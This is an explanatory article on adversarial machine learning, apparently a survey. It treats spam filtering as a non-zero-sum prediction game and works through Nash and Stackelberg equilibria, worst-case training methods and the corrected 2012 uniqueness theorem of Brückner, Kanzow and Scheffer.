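# Non-zero-sum prediction games between learners and strategic data generators

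## A learner and a data generator with different goals

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner, who chooses a predictive model, and a data generator, who can change the data that the model will face. Each player's result depends on both choices. The standard example is email spam filtering. The email provider, as learner, wants a filter that makes few errors and blocks almost no legitimate mail. The spammer wants messages delivered and can rewrite them to get past the filter, although rewriting takes work and may spoil the advertisement. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, and non-zero-sum if their goals may conflict but are not exact opposites. Spam filtering is arguably non-zero-sum, since blocking a customer's invoice hurts the provider without helping the spammer.

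Brückner's doctoral thesis *Prediction Games* (University of Potsdam, 2012) lists several other settings with the same structure. Credit card thieves adjust the size and place of their purchases to avoid triggering an alarm, and intruders vary their attacks on a computer network to stay hidden. In another example, a pharmacologist predicts which drug combination will work, doctors prescribe it, and the virus mutates under that treatment, although nobody is trying to evade the prediction.

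Most learning methods assume that the data they will be applied to come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, a filter that did well on a large sample of last month's mail will probably do well on next month's. Releasing the filter breaks the assumption because spammers write message templates with current filters in mind. Networks of hijacked computers then fill in the templates and send them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) warned that a classifier can get worse rapidly after deployment as the adversary learns to defeat it. *“In vivo” spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) objected that researchers generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting texts. Retraining on newer mail helps until the senders adapt to the new filter. To anticipate them, a learner has to choose a filter that works on the mail they will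 write once it is in place, which requires some account of what they want.

### The two cost functions

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, express each player's goal as a cost to minimise. The game starts from a sample $D$ of $n$ past emails. Email $x_i$ has the label $y_i = +1$ if it is spam and $y_i = -1$ if it is legitimate. The learner chooses a list of weights $w$, which fixes the filter. The data generator chooses a changed sample $\dot D$, in which each $x_i$ becomes $\dot x_i$ and keeps its label, because a reworded advertisement is still spam. With L for the learner and G for the generator, the costs are

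$$\theta_L(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_L\,\Omega_L(w)$$

$$\theta_G(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,\ell_G\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_G\,\Omega_G(D,\dot D)$$

The learner's and the data generator's objectives are each a weighted sum of losses on the changed data plus a regulariser, a term that penalises extreme choices.

The score $f_w(x)$ comes from a linear classifier. A feature map $\phi$ turns an email $x$ into a list of numbers, for instance a 1 for every dictionary word that occurs in it and a 0 for every other word. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so $f_w(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)$. An email is classified as spam if its score is positive and delivered if its score is negative.

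A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to the score. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so researchers use smooth substitutes for the error count. One is the logistic loss, $\ell_L=\log(1+e^{-y f})$, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. For the sender, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, use $\ell_G=\log(1+e^{f})$, which does not depend on the label $y$. A sender with this loss wants a low score, and therefore delivery, whatever the message is.

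The cost factors $c_{L,i}$ and $c_{G,i}$ are positive numbers that set how much each email matters to the learner and the data generator, and each player's factors sum to one. A provider may put a heavy weight on legitimate mail, because a wrongly blocked message can be critical to the business, and a lighter weight on missed spam, which uses processing and storage. That use adds up when a provider handles a lot of email. The filter that Brückner helped build for the German web host STRATO handled several hundred million emails a day, according to Berlin Buzzwords' *Michael Brückner* (2012), a conference biography.

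The term $\Omega_G$ is the transformation cost, which penalizes moving the data away from their original form. Brückner and Scheffer define it as half the squared distance between $\phi(\dot x_i)$ and $\phi(x_i)$, averaged over the emails. The strength $\rho_G$ sets how heavily these changes are penalized. The learner's term $\Omega_L$ is half the squared length of $w$, which discourages large weights. The learner needs this penalty because $\dot D$ is only a guess at future mail. It is the old sample as it would look after the senders' changes, and the real future mail arrives after both players have chosen.

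Suppose that a spam filter uses three words, with weight 1.5 for "winner", 1 for "free" and −3.5 for "meeting", and that a spam message contains the first two. Its score is 2.5, so the filter blocks it. The sender's loss is 2.58 and the learner's is 0.08. If the sender adds "meeting", the score drops to −1 and the message gets through. The sender's loss falls to 0.31, while the learner's rises to 1.31. Changing one word also adds a penalty of $\rho_G/2$ to the sender's loss. At $\rho_G=1$, the sender's total is 0.81, lower than for any other combination of the three words. At $\rho_G=5$, the total is 2.81, so the sender does better to leave the message unchanged, with a total of 2.58.

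The two players' losses are opposed on spam but identical on legitimate mail. Setting $y=-1$ in the learner's loss gives $\log(1+e^{f})$, which is exactly the sender's loss, so both players want the message delivered. The game includes legitimate mail because Brückner treats all senders, honest and abusive, as one player, on the ground that they share an interest in delivery and do not compete with one another. The players' objectives also differ because the transformation cost, which reflects the sender's effort in rewriting, does not appear in the learner's cost.

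Financial estimates also suggest that the game is not purely hostile, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about 200 million worldwide. This 100-to-1 ratio does not by itself rule out a purely hostile game, because multiplying all of one player's costs by a constant does not change that player's choices. The game is not purely hostile if moving from one outcome to another can help one player without hurting the other, or help both.

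The generator can also have a goal other than a low score. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the generator has a desired prediction for every data point. It shifts the data to move the model's output towards that prediction, while keeping the data near the original. The desired prediction may be close to the true value or far from it.

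### One table, several solutions

When each player's cost depends on both players' actions, the "best filter" is undefined without an assumption about the other player. A game with two filters and two ways of writing a spam campaign is enough to show the main candidates for that assumption. The game is a standard example that *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses to explain commitment, rewritten here with costs in place of gains.

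| | Sender plays X | Sender plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | learner 2, sender 0 | learner 0, sender 1 |
| **Filter B** | learner 3, sender 1 | learner 1, sender 0 |

A best response is the action that minimises a player's cost, given what the other player does. The sender's best response to filter A is X, which gives it a cost of 0 instead of 1, and its best response to filter B is Y. The learner's best response is filter A in both columns, because its cost is 2 instead of 3 in one column and 0 instead of 1 in the other.

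A learner who doesn't know the sender's costs can still make the worst-case choice, which is the model that minimizes the learner's greatest possible cost and so attains $\min_w \max_{\dot D}\theta_L(w,\dot D)$. Filter A can cost the learner at most 2 and filter B at most 3, so a cautious learner picks A.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, each a best response to the other. For a prediction game this means a pair $(w^*,\dot D^*)$ with

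$$\theta_L(w^*,\dot D^*)\le\theta_L(w,\dot D^*)\quad\text{and}\quad\theta_G(w^*,\dot D^*)\le\theta_G(w^*,\dot D)$$

for every other $w$ and $\dot D$. In the table only A with X qualifies. Against B the sender would switch to Y, and against Y the learner would switch back to A. The learner again ends up with filter A at cost 2. The agreement with the worst case is a feature of these numbers: X happens to be both the sender's most harmful action and the one that serves the sender best against A. In larger games the two solutions can differ, as a regression example later on will show.

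Now let the learner go first. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits to an action and foresees the best response of the other, the follower. The learner then solves

$$\min_{w}\ \theta_L\big(w,\dot D(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \dot D(w)\in\arg\min_{\dot D}\theta_G(w,\dot D)$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with a second one among its constraints. Where the sender has several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer let the learner assume the one most harmful to it. If the learner commits to A, the sender plays X and the learner's loss is 2. If the learner commits to B, the sender plays Y and the learner's loss is 1. The learner should therefore commit to B, even though B is the worse filter in both columns, because doing so leads the sender to play Y instead of X. The sender's loss is 0 in either case, so the learner reduces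 its own loss without harming the sender.

The learner cannot reduce its cost this way in a zero-sum game. If every sender cost in the table were the negative of the learner's cost, the sender would play X against both filters, and committing to B would give the learner a cost of 3.

Conitzer stresses that the commitment must be binding. A learner who only announces B has a reason to go back on it, because once the sender plays Y, the learner's loss is 0 with filter A and 1 with filter B. The sender foresees this and plays X anyway. Conitzer also shows that a leader can gain more by committing to a random choice between actions. If the learner binds itself to use B with probability 0.51 and A otherwise, and the sender knows the probabilities but not which filter was drawn, the sender still does better with Y, and the learner's expected loss falls to 0.51. This loss approaches 0.5 as the probability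 of B is lowered toward 0.5.

The same structure appears outside game theory in work on performative prediction, which studies models whose use shifts the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the Stackelberg game as a special case in which the shift is a follower's best response.

### What the table leaves open

Everything above assumed that the sender's costs are known, and the gain from committing to B depends on that assumption. If the sender wants to do damage and plays X, the learner's cost is 3, one more than the worst case under the cautious choice, A. Later work therefore has to start by specifying what the data generator wants, whether by assuming hostility, writing down a cost function, or allowing for uncertainty about that function.

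The order of moves matters just as much, and spam filtering includes every possible order, which Brückner distinguishes by where the filter sits. With a filter on outgoing mail, the spammer has to guess the filter before sending, since a wrong guess is likely to get the account blocked. The provider has to guess the spam, since letting it out may lead other providers to block the server. Neither sees the other's choice first, so the moves are in effect simultaneous and the Nash equilibrium is the natural solution. When a security company releases a filter to its customers at intervals, spammers can study it until the next release, which makes the learner a Stackelberg leader. A provider who filters incoming mail on its own server may already have the new messages, without labels, when it builds the filter. The generator has then moved first, and the learner faces a statistical problem in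 which training and test data differ. Real cases fall between these types. Because providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters, Brückner and colleagues regard a fully informed follower as a pessimistic approximation.

The game can have more than one equilibrium. If filter A costs the learner 2 instead of 0 when the sender plays Y, and the rest of the table stays the same, then A with X and B with Y are both Nash equilibria. If the learner aims for the second and the sender for the first, they end up with B against X, at costs of 3 and 1, and both do worse than in either equilibrium. In general, the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Brückner and colleagues therefore hold that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if it is unique, and they looked for conditions on the losses, cost factors and regularisers that guarantee a unique equilibrium. A learner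 who moves first avoids this problem, because the sender reacts to a filter already in place and does not have to guess which equilibrium the learner has in mind.

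## Worst-case training and the first game with attacker costs, 2002 to 2008

A learner that trains for the worst case treats the game as zero-sum and needs no cost function for the sender, only a set of data that the sender might produce. The worst-case methods that appeared between 2002 and 2007 take this approach and differ mainly in the set they use. Dalvi and colleagues departed from this approach in 2004 by specifying the sender's gains and costs.

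### Worst cases over distributions and intervals

In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues treated the probability distribution of the data as uncertain. Their method assumes only that the mean and covariance matrix of each class are known. These describe where the class's points are centred and how widely they spread in each direction. The method chooses the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case error probability over all distributions with those means and covariances.

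The conference version, *Minimax Probability Machine*, by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, derives the method from a known bound. If the mean of a class lies $d$ standard deviations inside the boundary, at most a fraction $1/(1+d^2)$ of the class can fall on the wrong side, whatever the shape of the distribution. The learner therefore sets the boundary equally far from both means, counted in standard deviations, and picks the direction $w$ that makes this distance as large as possible. With means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, the distance is

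$$\kappa=\max_w\ \frac{w^{\top}(m_+-m_-)}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_-w}}$$

and the worst-case error is $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. Suppose there is one feature, the means are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1. Then $\kappa=2$ and the error is at most 20%. If both classes followed a normal distribution, the best boundary would be the same but the error would be only about 2.3%.

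The bound was loose on real data too. On a diabetes data set, the linear version guaranteed 31.2% accuracy and reached 73.8% on test data, compared with 70.1% for a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The guarantee also depends on the means and covariances not changing. The 2002 paper allows for errors in estimating them, but a spammer who adds the same innocent word to every message deliberately changes the mean.

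El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) modeled uncertainty in each data point. As Brückner and colleagues describe the method, each training point may lie anywhere in a hyper-rectangle around its recorded position, so each feature has its own interval. For a linear classifier, the worst position is always a corner of this box. If feature $j$ can move by up to $\delta_j$ in either direction, the movement can shift the score the wrong way by at most $\sum_j\delta_j|w_j|$. The learner can include this amount directly in the loss, which discourages large weights on uncertain features. The approach is still in use. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) speeds up training for a version that replaces the box with a ball.

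### Deleting features at test time

The closest of these methods to spam filtering comes from Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their adversary can set up to $K$ features of every data point to zero, as when a spammer stops using certain words or a camera loses pixels. They start from the support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss $[1-yf]_+$, where $[z]_+$ means the larger of $z$ and 0. This loss is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The full objective is

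$$\min_w\ \frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\alpha_i}\ \big[1-y_i\,w^{\top}\big(x_i\circ(1-\alpha_i)\big)\big]_+$$

$$\text{where}\quad \alpha_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=K$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}=1$ means that the adversary deletes feature $j$ from email $i$, $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $C$ sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty on large $w$.

There are far too many ways of choosing $K$ features to try them all, but for a fixed filter the worst choice is easy to find. Feature $j$ contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ towards the correct classification of email $i$, so the adversary deletes the $K$ features with the largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis then use linear-programming duality to rewrite the sum of the $K$ largest contributions as a minimum:

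$$s_i=\min_{z_i,\,v_i}\ Kz_i+\sum_jv_{ij}\quad\text{where}\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge0$$

At the solution, $z_i$ equals the $K$-th largest contribution, and $v_{ij}$ is the amount by which feature $j$ exceeds it. With the maximum gone, the learner minimises over all the variables at once, with loss $[1-y_iw^{\top}x_i+s_i]_+$ for each email. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably, but it is large, with roughly one variable for every feature of every email.

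Globerson and Roweis could compute the solution for the stronger, more pessimistic adversary, which can delete different words from each email. A weaker adversary that must delete the same $K$ words from every email makes the problem harder, because finding the best deletion no longer splits into one easy problem per email. They found no efficient method for this case.

The three-word filter from the previous section has weights of 1.5 for "winner", 1 for "free" and −3.5 for "meeting". With $K=1$, deleting "winner" from a spam message that contains the first two words lowers its score from 2.5 to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero. Deleting "meeting" from a legitimate message that contains "free" and "meeting" raises its score from −2.5 to 1, for a loss of 2. In this example, the learner therefore prepares only for damage to legitimate mail, which no sender who wants their mail delivered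 would inflict.

In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors explicitly interpret the problem as a zero-sum game in which the adversary receives the value of the objective, $f$, and the learner receives $-f$. They concede that real spammers may know less about the filter than this adversary does, but argue that a filter built for the worst deletions is also robust to any others and avoids relying on a few words even when nobody is attacking.

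The 2006 experiments support the second half of that defence better than the first. Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 emails from a public collection of 4,601, and their filter made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even with no words deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it made fewer errors with up to about 20 of 185 words deleted. Beyond that, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. In their tests on handwritten digits, they deleted pixels at random and chose $K$ on held-out images with the same deletions. This is a good test of robustness to missing data, but not of robustness to deletions chosen by an opponent.

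*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) extended the idea to any set of changes that do not affect the correct label, such as small rotations of a digit or "V1agra" for "Viagra". The learner minimises the loss under the worst change in the set. If the score is linear in the weights, each possible change gives a convex loss, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex, so any local minimum of the training problem is a global one. The learner needs only a procedure for finding the worst change to a given email. For spam, Teo and colleagues let the adversary multiply the counts of up to $K$ words by a factor between a lower and an upper limit. Deletion is the special case with limits 0 and 1. On 7,500 test emails the ordinary support vector machine classified 74.75% correctly, the deletion method 81.73% and the scaling method 83.71%. The best scaling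 filter allowed for ten changed words, with counts between half and eight times the original. Adversarial training of neural networks later used the same pattern of a maximum inside a minimum.

The number $K$ and the limits on scaling restrict the adversary as a transformation cost does in a non-zero-sum game, but crudely, because the adversary can make any change within the limits at no cost and no change beyond them. Dekel and Shamir used the same kind of adversary in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (2008), which approximates the problem with linear programming.

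### A price for every change

Dalvi and colleagues gave the two players separate utilities, which are gains to maximise instead of costs to minimise. Let $h$ be the filter and $A(x)$ the message that the sender makes out of $x$. Leaving aside a charge for measuring features, which is negligible for email, the expected utilities are

$$U_L=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,u_L\big(h(A(x)),y\big)$$

$$U_G=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\Big[u_G\big(h(A(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

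The function $W$ adds up a penalty for each feature the sender changes. In the experiments, the sender gains 20 for every spam message delivered and nothing otherwise. The learner gains 1 for every correct decision, loses 1 for every missed spam message, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every blocked legitimate message. The sender cannot alter legitimate mail.

The filter is naive Bayes, which learns the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The excess is $\text{gap}(x)$. For a blocked message, the sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that reduces the total by at least $\text{gap}(x)$. This is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues solve it quickly by rounding the logarithms to a grid and using dynamic programming.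 If the changes cost less than the 20 units that delivery is worth, the sender makes them. Otherwise the sender sends the message unchanged.

Suppose the weights of the three-word filter are such logarithms, the threshold is 0 and every change has a cost of 1. The message with "winner" and "free" has a gap of 2.5. Adding "meeting" closes the gap at a cost of 1, while closing it by deletion requires removing both spam words, at a cost of 2. The sender therefore adds only "meeting", because lowering the score further would bring no extra benefit.

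The learner's reply rests on working backwards from the message received. If the sender follows this plan, the probability of seeing a message $\dot x$ as spam is no longer the one in the training data but the total over all originals that the sender would turn into it:

$$P_G(\dot x\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=\dot x}P(x\mid +)$$

The learner uses this probability to calculate expected utilities as usual, then makes the decision with the higher one. A message with "winner", "free" and "meeting" now looks suspicious, because a spammer would have produced it by adding "meeting" to the common spam message "winner, free". A message can have very many possible originals, but Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only those one change away was enough in practice.

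They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A program played the sender in three ways: adding up to 20 words, adding up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replacing up to 20 words with synonyms. These are the errors when a blocked legitimate message costs the learner 10:

| Spam in the test | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate mail blocked | Aware filter: spam missed | Aware filter: legitimate mail blocked |
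|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Words added | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Words added, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the aware filter recovered all of that loss. The pattern was the same at a penalty of 1,000. When the sender added words, the ordinary filter missed 481 spam messages and the aware filter missed 164.

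These figures show how much the learner gains when its model of the sender is exactly right, because the program altered the test messages by the same plan that the aware filter assumes. The fall in blocked legitimate mail depends on the same assumption. A sender who follows the plan would never send "winner, free" undisguised, so the aware filter classifies such a message as legitimate and delivers it. By the formula, it would also deliver the most obvious spam if the sender had not disguised it.

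In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected to another part of the set-up, calling it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. They also gave efficient algorithms that let an attacker learn enough about a linear filter to get past it. The assumption is therefore somewhat less damaging than their objection suggests, at least when the filter is linear and the attacker can probe it freely.

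### One round of replies

The game was already non-zero-sum, because one player's utility could change without an equal and opposite change in the other's. If the learner releases a wrongly blocked invoice, the learner's utility rises from −10 to 1 and the sender's does not change. If a spammer adds three words where one would do, the spammer loses 2 and the learner gains nothing.

Dalvi and colleagues computed a short sequence of replies rather than an equilibrium. The learner trains a filter as if nobody would tamper with the mail, the sender replies to that filter, the learner replies to the sender, and the calculation ends. The sender assumes throughout that the learner is unaware of the tampering. The learner's second filter gives the sender a reason to change the messages again, so the final pair of actions need not be a Nash equilibrium. It is not a Stackelberg equilibrium either,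 because the learner chooses its filter without anticipating the sender's next reply.

They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in one special case, where each change of one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message. For general costs, they did not settle whether an equilibrium exists, and they thought computing one was hopeless. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible filters, so five features allow more than four billion filters.

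They also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the sender training a new naive Bayes model each round to imitate the current filter. The aware filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the game never settled, and the learner's utility alternated between two values. The sender adds the words that look most innocent to its spam. The next filter learns that these words occur in spam, so the sender drops them, after which they look innocent again. Taking turns may fail to find an equilibrium even when one exists, so this cycle doesn't prove that there is none.

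### When the generator commits first

Fixing the order of moves also gives a definite solution. Liu and Chawla (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011) made the data generator the leader, which commits to a change in the data while anticipating the model the learner will fit in response. In the table of two filters in the previous section, a sender who leads would choose X, because the learner answers either campaign with filter A. The learner then has a cost of 2 and, because it moves second, cannot influence the sender by committing to filter B.

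Brückner and Scheffer object that this order conflicts with the usual idea of an adversarial problem. A generator who moves first reveals how future data will differ from past data before the learner chooses a model. The learner then only has to minimise its loss on the transformed data, which is an ordinary fitting problem, and the generator faces all the strategic difficulty. Among the spam-filtering cases described earlier, only the provider that filters mail already on its own server is in roughly this position.

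## Simultaneous moves and the conditions for one equilibrium, 2009 to 2012

A provider that filters outgoing mail and a spammer trying to get past the filter have to guess each other's choice, so neither can lead. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer proposed the Nash equilibrium as the solution for this case. In their game, which they later called the Nash prediction game, both players act once, at the same time and without randomising. The learner picks the weights $w$, and the data generator picks a vector to add to the feature list of each email. Each player knows both cost functions and both sets of allowed actions, and tries to minimise its own cost. If the learner can add each new batch of mail to its training data and update the filter, Brückner and colleagues suggest treating the contest as repeated plays of the same game.

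The 2009 paper identifies three problems. A generator who accepts a worse result to hurt the learner can leave the learner worse off with the equilibrium filter than with the worst-case filter. The game may also have no equilibrium. If it has several, the players may aim at different ones, and this mismatch, described earlier, can also leave the learner worse off than the worst-case filter would. If there is only one equilibrium, each player can calculate it alone and both will arrive at the same pair of actions. The paper's main result was therefore a theorem about uniqueness.

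### The 2009 theorem and its flaw

The theorem required only mild conditions. Both losses had to be twice differentiable and convex in the score, meaning that their slopes never decrease as the score rises. The regularisers had to be strictly convex, as a squared length is. For any fixed label, one player's loss had to rise with the score while the other's fell. Spam meets this last condition, since a higher score is good for the learner and bad for the sender. Brückner and Scheffer concluded that a game meeting all these conditions has exactly one equilibrium, however weak the regularisation.

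Their proof depended on showing that a certain matrix, built from the second derivatives of both cost functions, is positive definite. A matrix $A$ is positive definite if $v^{\top}Av>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. They split the matrix into two parts and calculated the eigenvalues of each, which are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it maps to multiples of themselves. One part had no negative eigenvalues and the other had only positive ones, so they concluded that the sum is positive definite.

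In 2010 Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found that this step fails, as Brückner and colleagues recount in a preprint of August 2011. The inference is valid for symmetric matrices, but the matrix of a prediction game is generally not symmetric, because its off-diagonal entries come from two different cost functions. A small example shows what can go wrong:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

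Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. Neither matrix is positive definite, since $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^{\top}Av=-2$ for both.

The theorem was false as well as unproved. One counterexample has a single spam email with one feature of value 45, the logistic losses of the 2009 paper, $\rho_L=1$ and $\rho_G=0.01$. This game meets every condition of the theorem but has three equilibria, in which the email's score is about 1.4, 2.7 and 4.9.

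Kanzow joined Brückner and Scheffer in writing the 2012 paper, which withdraws the old theorem and proves one with stronger conditions.

### When an equilibrium exists

From here on, $x_i$ and $\dot x_i$ stand for the feature lists of email $i$ before and after the change. Brückner and colleagues first give three conditions under which the game has at least one equilibrium:

- Both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives.
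- Both regularisers are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, and also have continuous second derivatives.
- Both players' sets of allowed actions are non-empty, convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members, and compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary.

Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to any action of the other, and that response changes continuously with the other's action. Mapping each pair of actions to the pair of best responses therefore defines a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this function has at least one fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium because each player's action is the best response to the other's.

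The requirement that the action sets be convex is awkward for text. A word is either in an email or not, and the set $\{0,1\}$ is not convex, so the model has to let the generator add a fraction of a word, such as 0.4. Brückner and colleagues expect that this extra freedom will typically make the learner more defensive than it should be, though still less so than worst-case training. The action sets must also be bounded, which is easier to arrange. In their experiments, they confine both players to balls whose radius can be arbitrarily large.

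### Why there is only one

To prove uniqueness, Brückner and colleagues replace the data generator with $n$ players, one for each email, who all have the cost function $\theta_G$. With the learner, the game has $n+1$ players. The equilibria stay the same because $\theta_G$ is smooth and convex in all the emails together, so if changing any single email cannot lower the cost, changing several at once cannot either. In the larger game, each player's cost can be multiplied by its own positive weight $r_i$, which helps with the algebra and does not change that player's best responses.

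The rest of the argument uses a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. Stack the slopes of all the players' costs, each with respect to that player's own action, into one long vector called the pseudo-gradient:

$$g_r(w,\dot x)=\big(r_0\nabla_{w}\theta_L,\ r_1\nabla_{\dot x_1}\theta_G,\ \dots,\ r_n\nabla_{\dot x_n}\theta_G\big)$$

An ordinary gradient contains the slopes of a single function. This vector mixes the slopes of two, so in general there is no landscape on which all the players are walking downhill. Write $a$ for a complete set of actions $(w,\dot x)$. Rosen's condition is that $g_r$ is strictly monotone, which means that for any two different sets of actions $a$ and $a'$

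$$\big(g_r(a)-g_r(a')\big)^{\top}(a-a')>0$$

Two equilibria would contradict this inequality. If $a$ is an equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by starting to move towards $a'$, so $g_r(a)^{\top}(a'-a)\ge0$. Likewise, if $a'$ is also an equilibrium, then $g_r(a')^{\top}(a-a')\ge0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\big(g_r(a)-g_r(a')\big)^{\top}(a-a')\le0$, but strict monotonicity requires the left-hand side to be positive.

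The pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone if its matrix of derivatives, the pseudo-Jacobian $J_r$, is positive definite at every allowed combination of actions. The error in the 2009 proof concerns this matrix.

A game with one email, one feature and cost factors of 1 shows where the new conditions come from. The costs are $\ell_L(w\dot x)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}w^2$ for the learner and $\ell_G(w\dot x)+\frac{\rho_G}{2}(\dot x-x)^2$ for the generator. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the slope and curvature of a loss at the current score. Then

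$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\dot x^2\,\ell_L''&w\dot x\,\ell_L''\\ w\dot x\,\ell_G''&w^2\,\ell_G''\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\rho_L&\ell_L'\\ \ell_G'&\rho_G\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the two curvatures are equal. The left-hand matrix is then symmetric, and for any vector $v=(p,q)$ it contributes $\ell_L''(\dot xp+wq)^2$ to $v^{\top}Jv$, which is never negative. The matrix of slopes contributes $\rho_Lp^2+(\ell_L'+\ell_G')pq+\rho_Gq^2$. This is positive for every $v$ other than zero exactly when

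$$\rho_L\rho_G>\Big(\frac{\ell_L'+\ell_G'}{2}\Big)^2$$

The formula also shows where the 2009 error lies. Brückner and Scheffer relied on the product $\ell_L'\ell_G'$ being negative or zero, which holds if one loss rises while the other falls. The eigenvalues of the slope matrix depend on that product, but positive definiteness depends on the sum of the slopes, which can be large even when they have opposite signs.

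With $n$ emails and general regularisers, Brückner and colleagues split the pseudo-Jacobian into three matrices. They give the learner weight $r_0=1$ and email $i$ weight $r_i=c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$, and check each matrix using a vector $v$ with a part $p$ for the filter and a part $q_i$ for each email.

The curvature matrix $J^{(1)}$ holds all the second derivatives of the losses. If the players' losses have equal curvature, these weights make it symmetric, and it contributes

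$$v^{\top}J^{(1)}v=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}\,\ell''_{L,i}\,\big(p^{\top}\dot x_i+q_i^{\top}w\big)^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The slope matrix $J^{(2)}$ holds the slopes of the losses off the diagonal. On the diagonal it has $\rho_L\lambda_L$ for the learner and $\rho_G\lambda_G$ for the generator, multiplied by the weights, where $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers anywhere on the action sets. Brückner and colleagues work out the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, the step missing in 2009, and find that all of them are positive exactly when

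$$4\,\rho_L\rho_G\lambda_L\lambda_G>\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}\,c_{G,i}\,\big(\ell'_{L,i}+\ell'_{G,i}\big)^2$$

The remainder $J^{(3)}$ contains any curvature the regularisers have beyond those minimum values. It can cause trouble only because of the weights $r_i$, since multiplying the rows of a matrix by different numbers can stop it being positive definite. This doesn't happen if all the weights equal 1 or the matrix has a separate block for each email.

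### The corrected theorem

Together with the existence conditions, three requirements guarantee exactly one equilibrium. First, the losses have equal second derivatives at every score and label, $\ell_L''(z,y)=\ell_G''(z,y)$. Second, the regularisation is strong enough:

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G\;>\;\tau^2\,\frac{c_L^{\top}c_G}{\lambda_L\lambda_G}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\tau=\sup_{x,\,y}\ \tfrac12\,\big|\ell_L'(f_w(x),y)+\ell_G'(f_w(x),y)\big|$$

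Here $c_L^{\top}c_G$ is the sum of the products $c_{L,i}c_{G,i}$ over all emails. Third, either the players have the same cost factor for every email, or the marginal cost of changing one email does not depend on how the generator changes the others. The squared distance used as the transformation cost is separable in this way, so the cost factors can differ freely.

The number $\tau$ is half the largest absolute value of the sum of the two slopes. If the losses are exact opposites, their slopes cancel and $\tau$ is zero, so any positive amount of regularisation satisfies the second requirement. The further the losses are from opposites, the more regularisation the theorem requires, so the players' common interests make uniqueness hard to guarantee.

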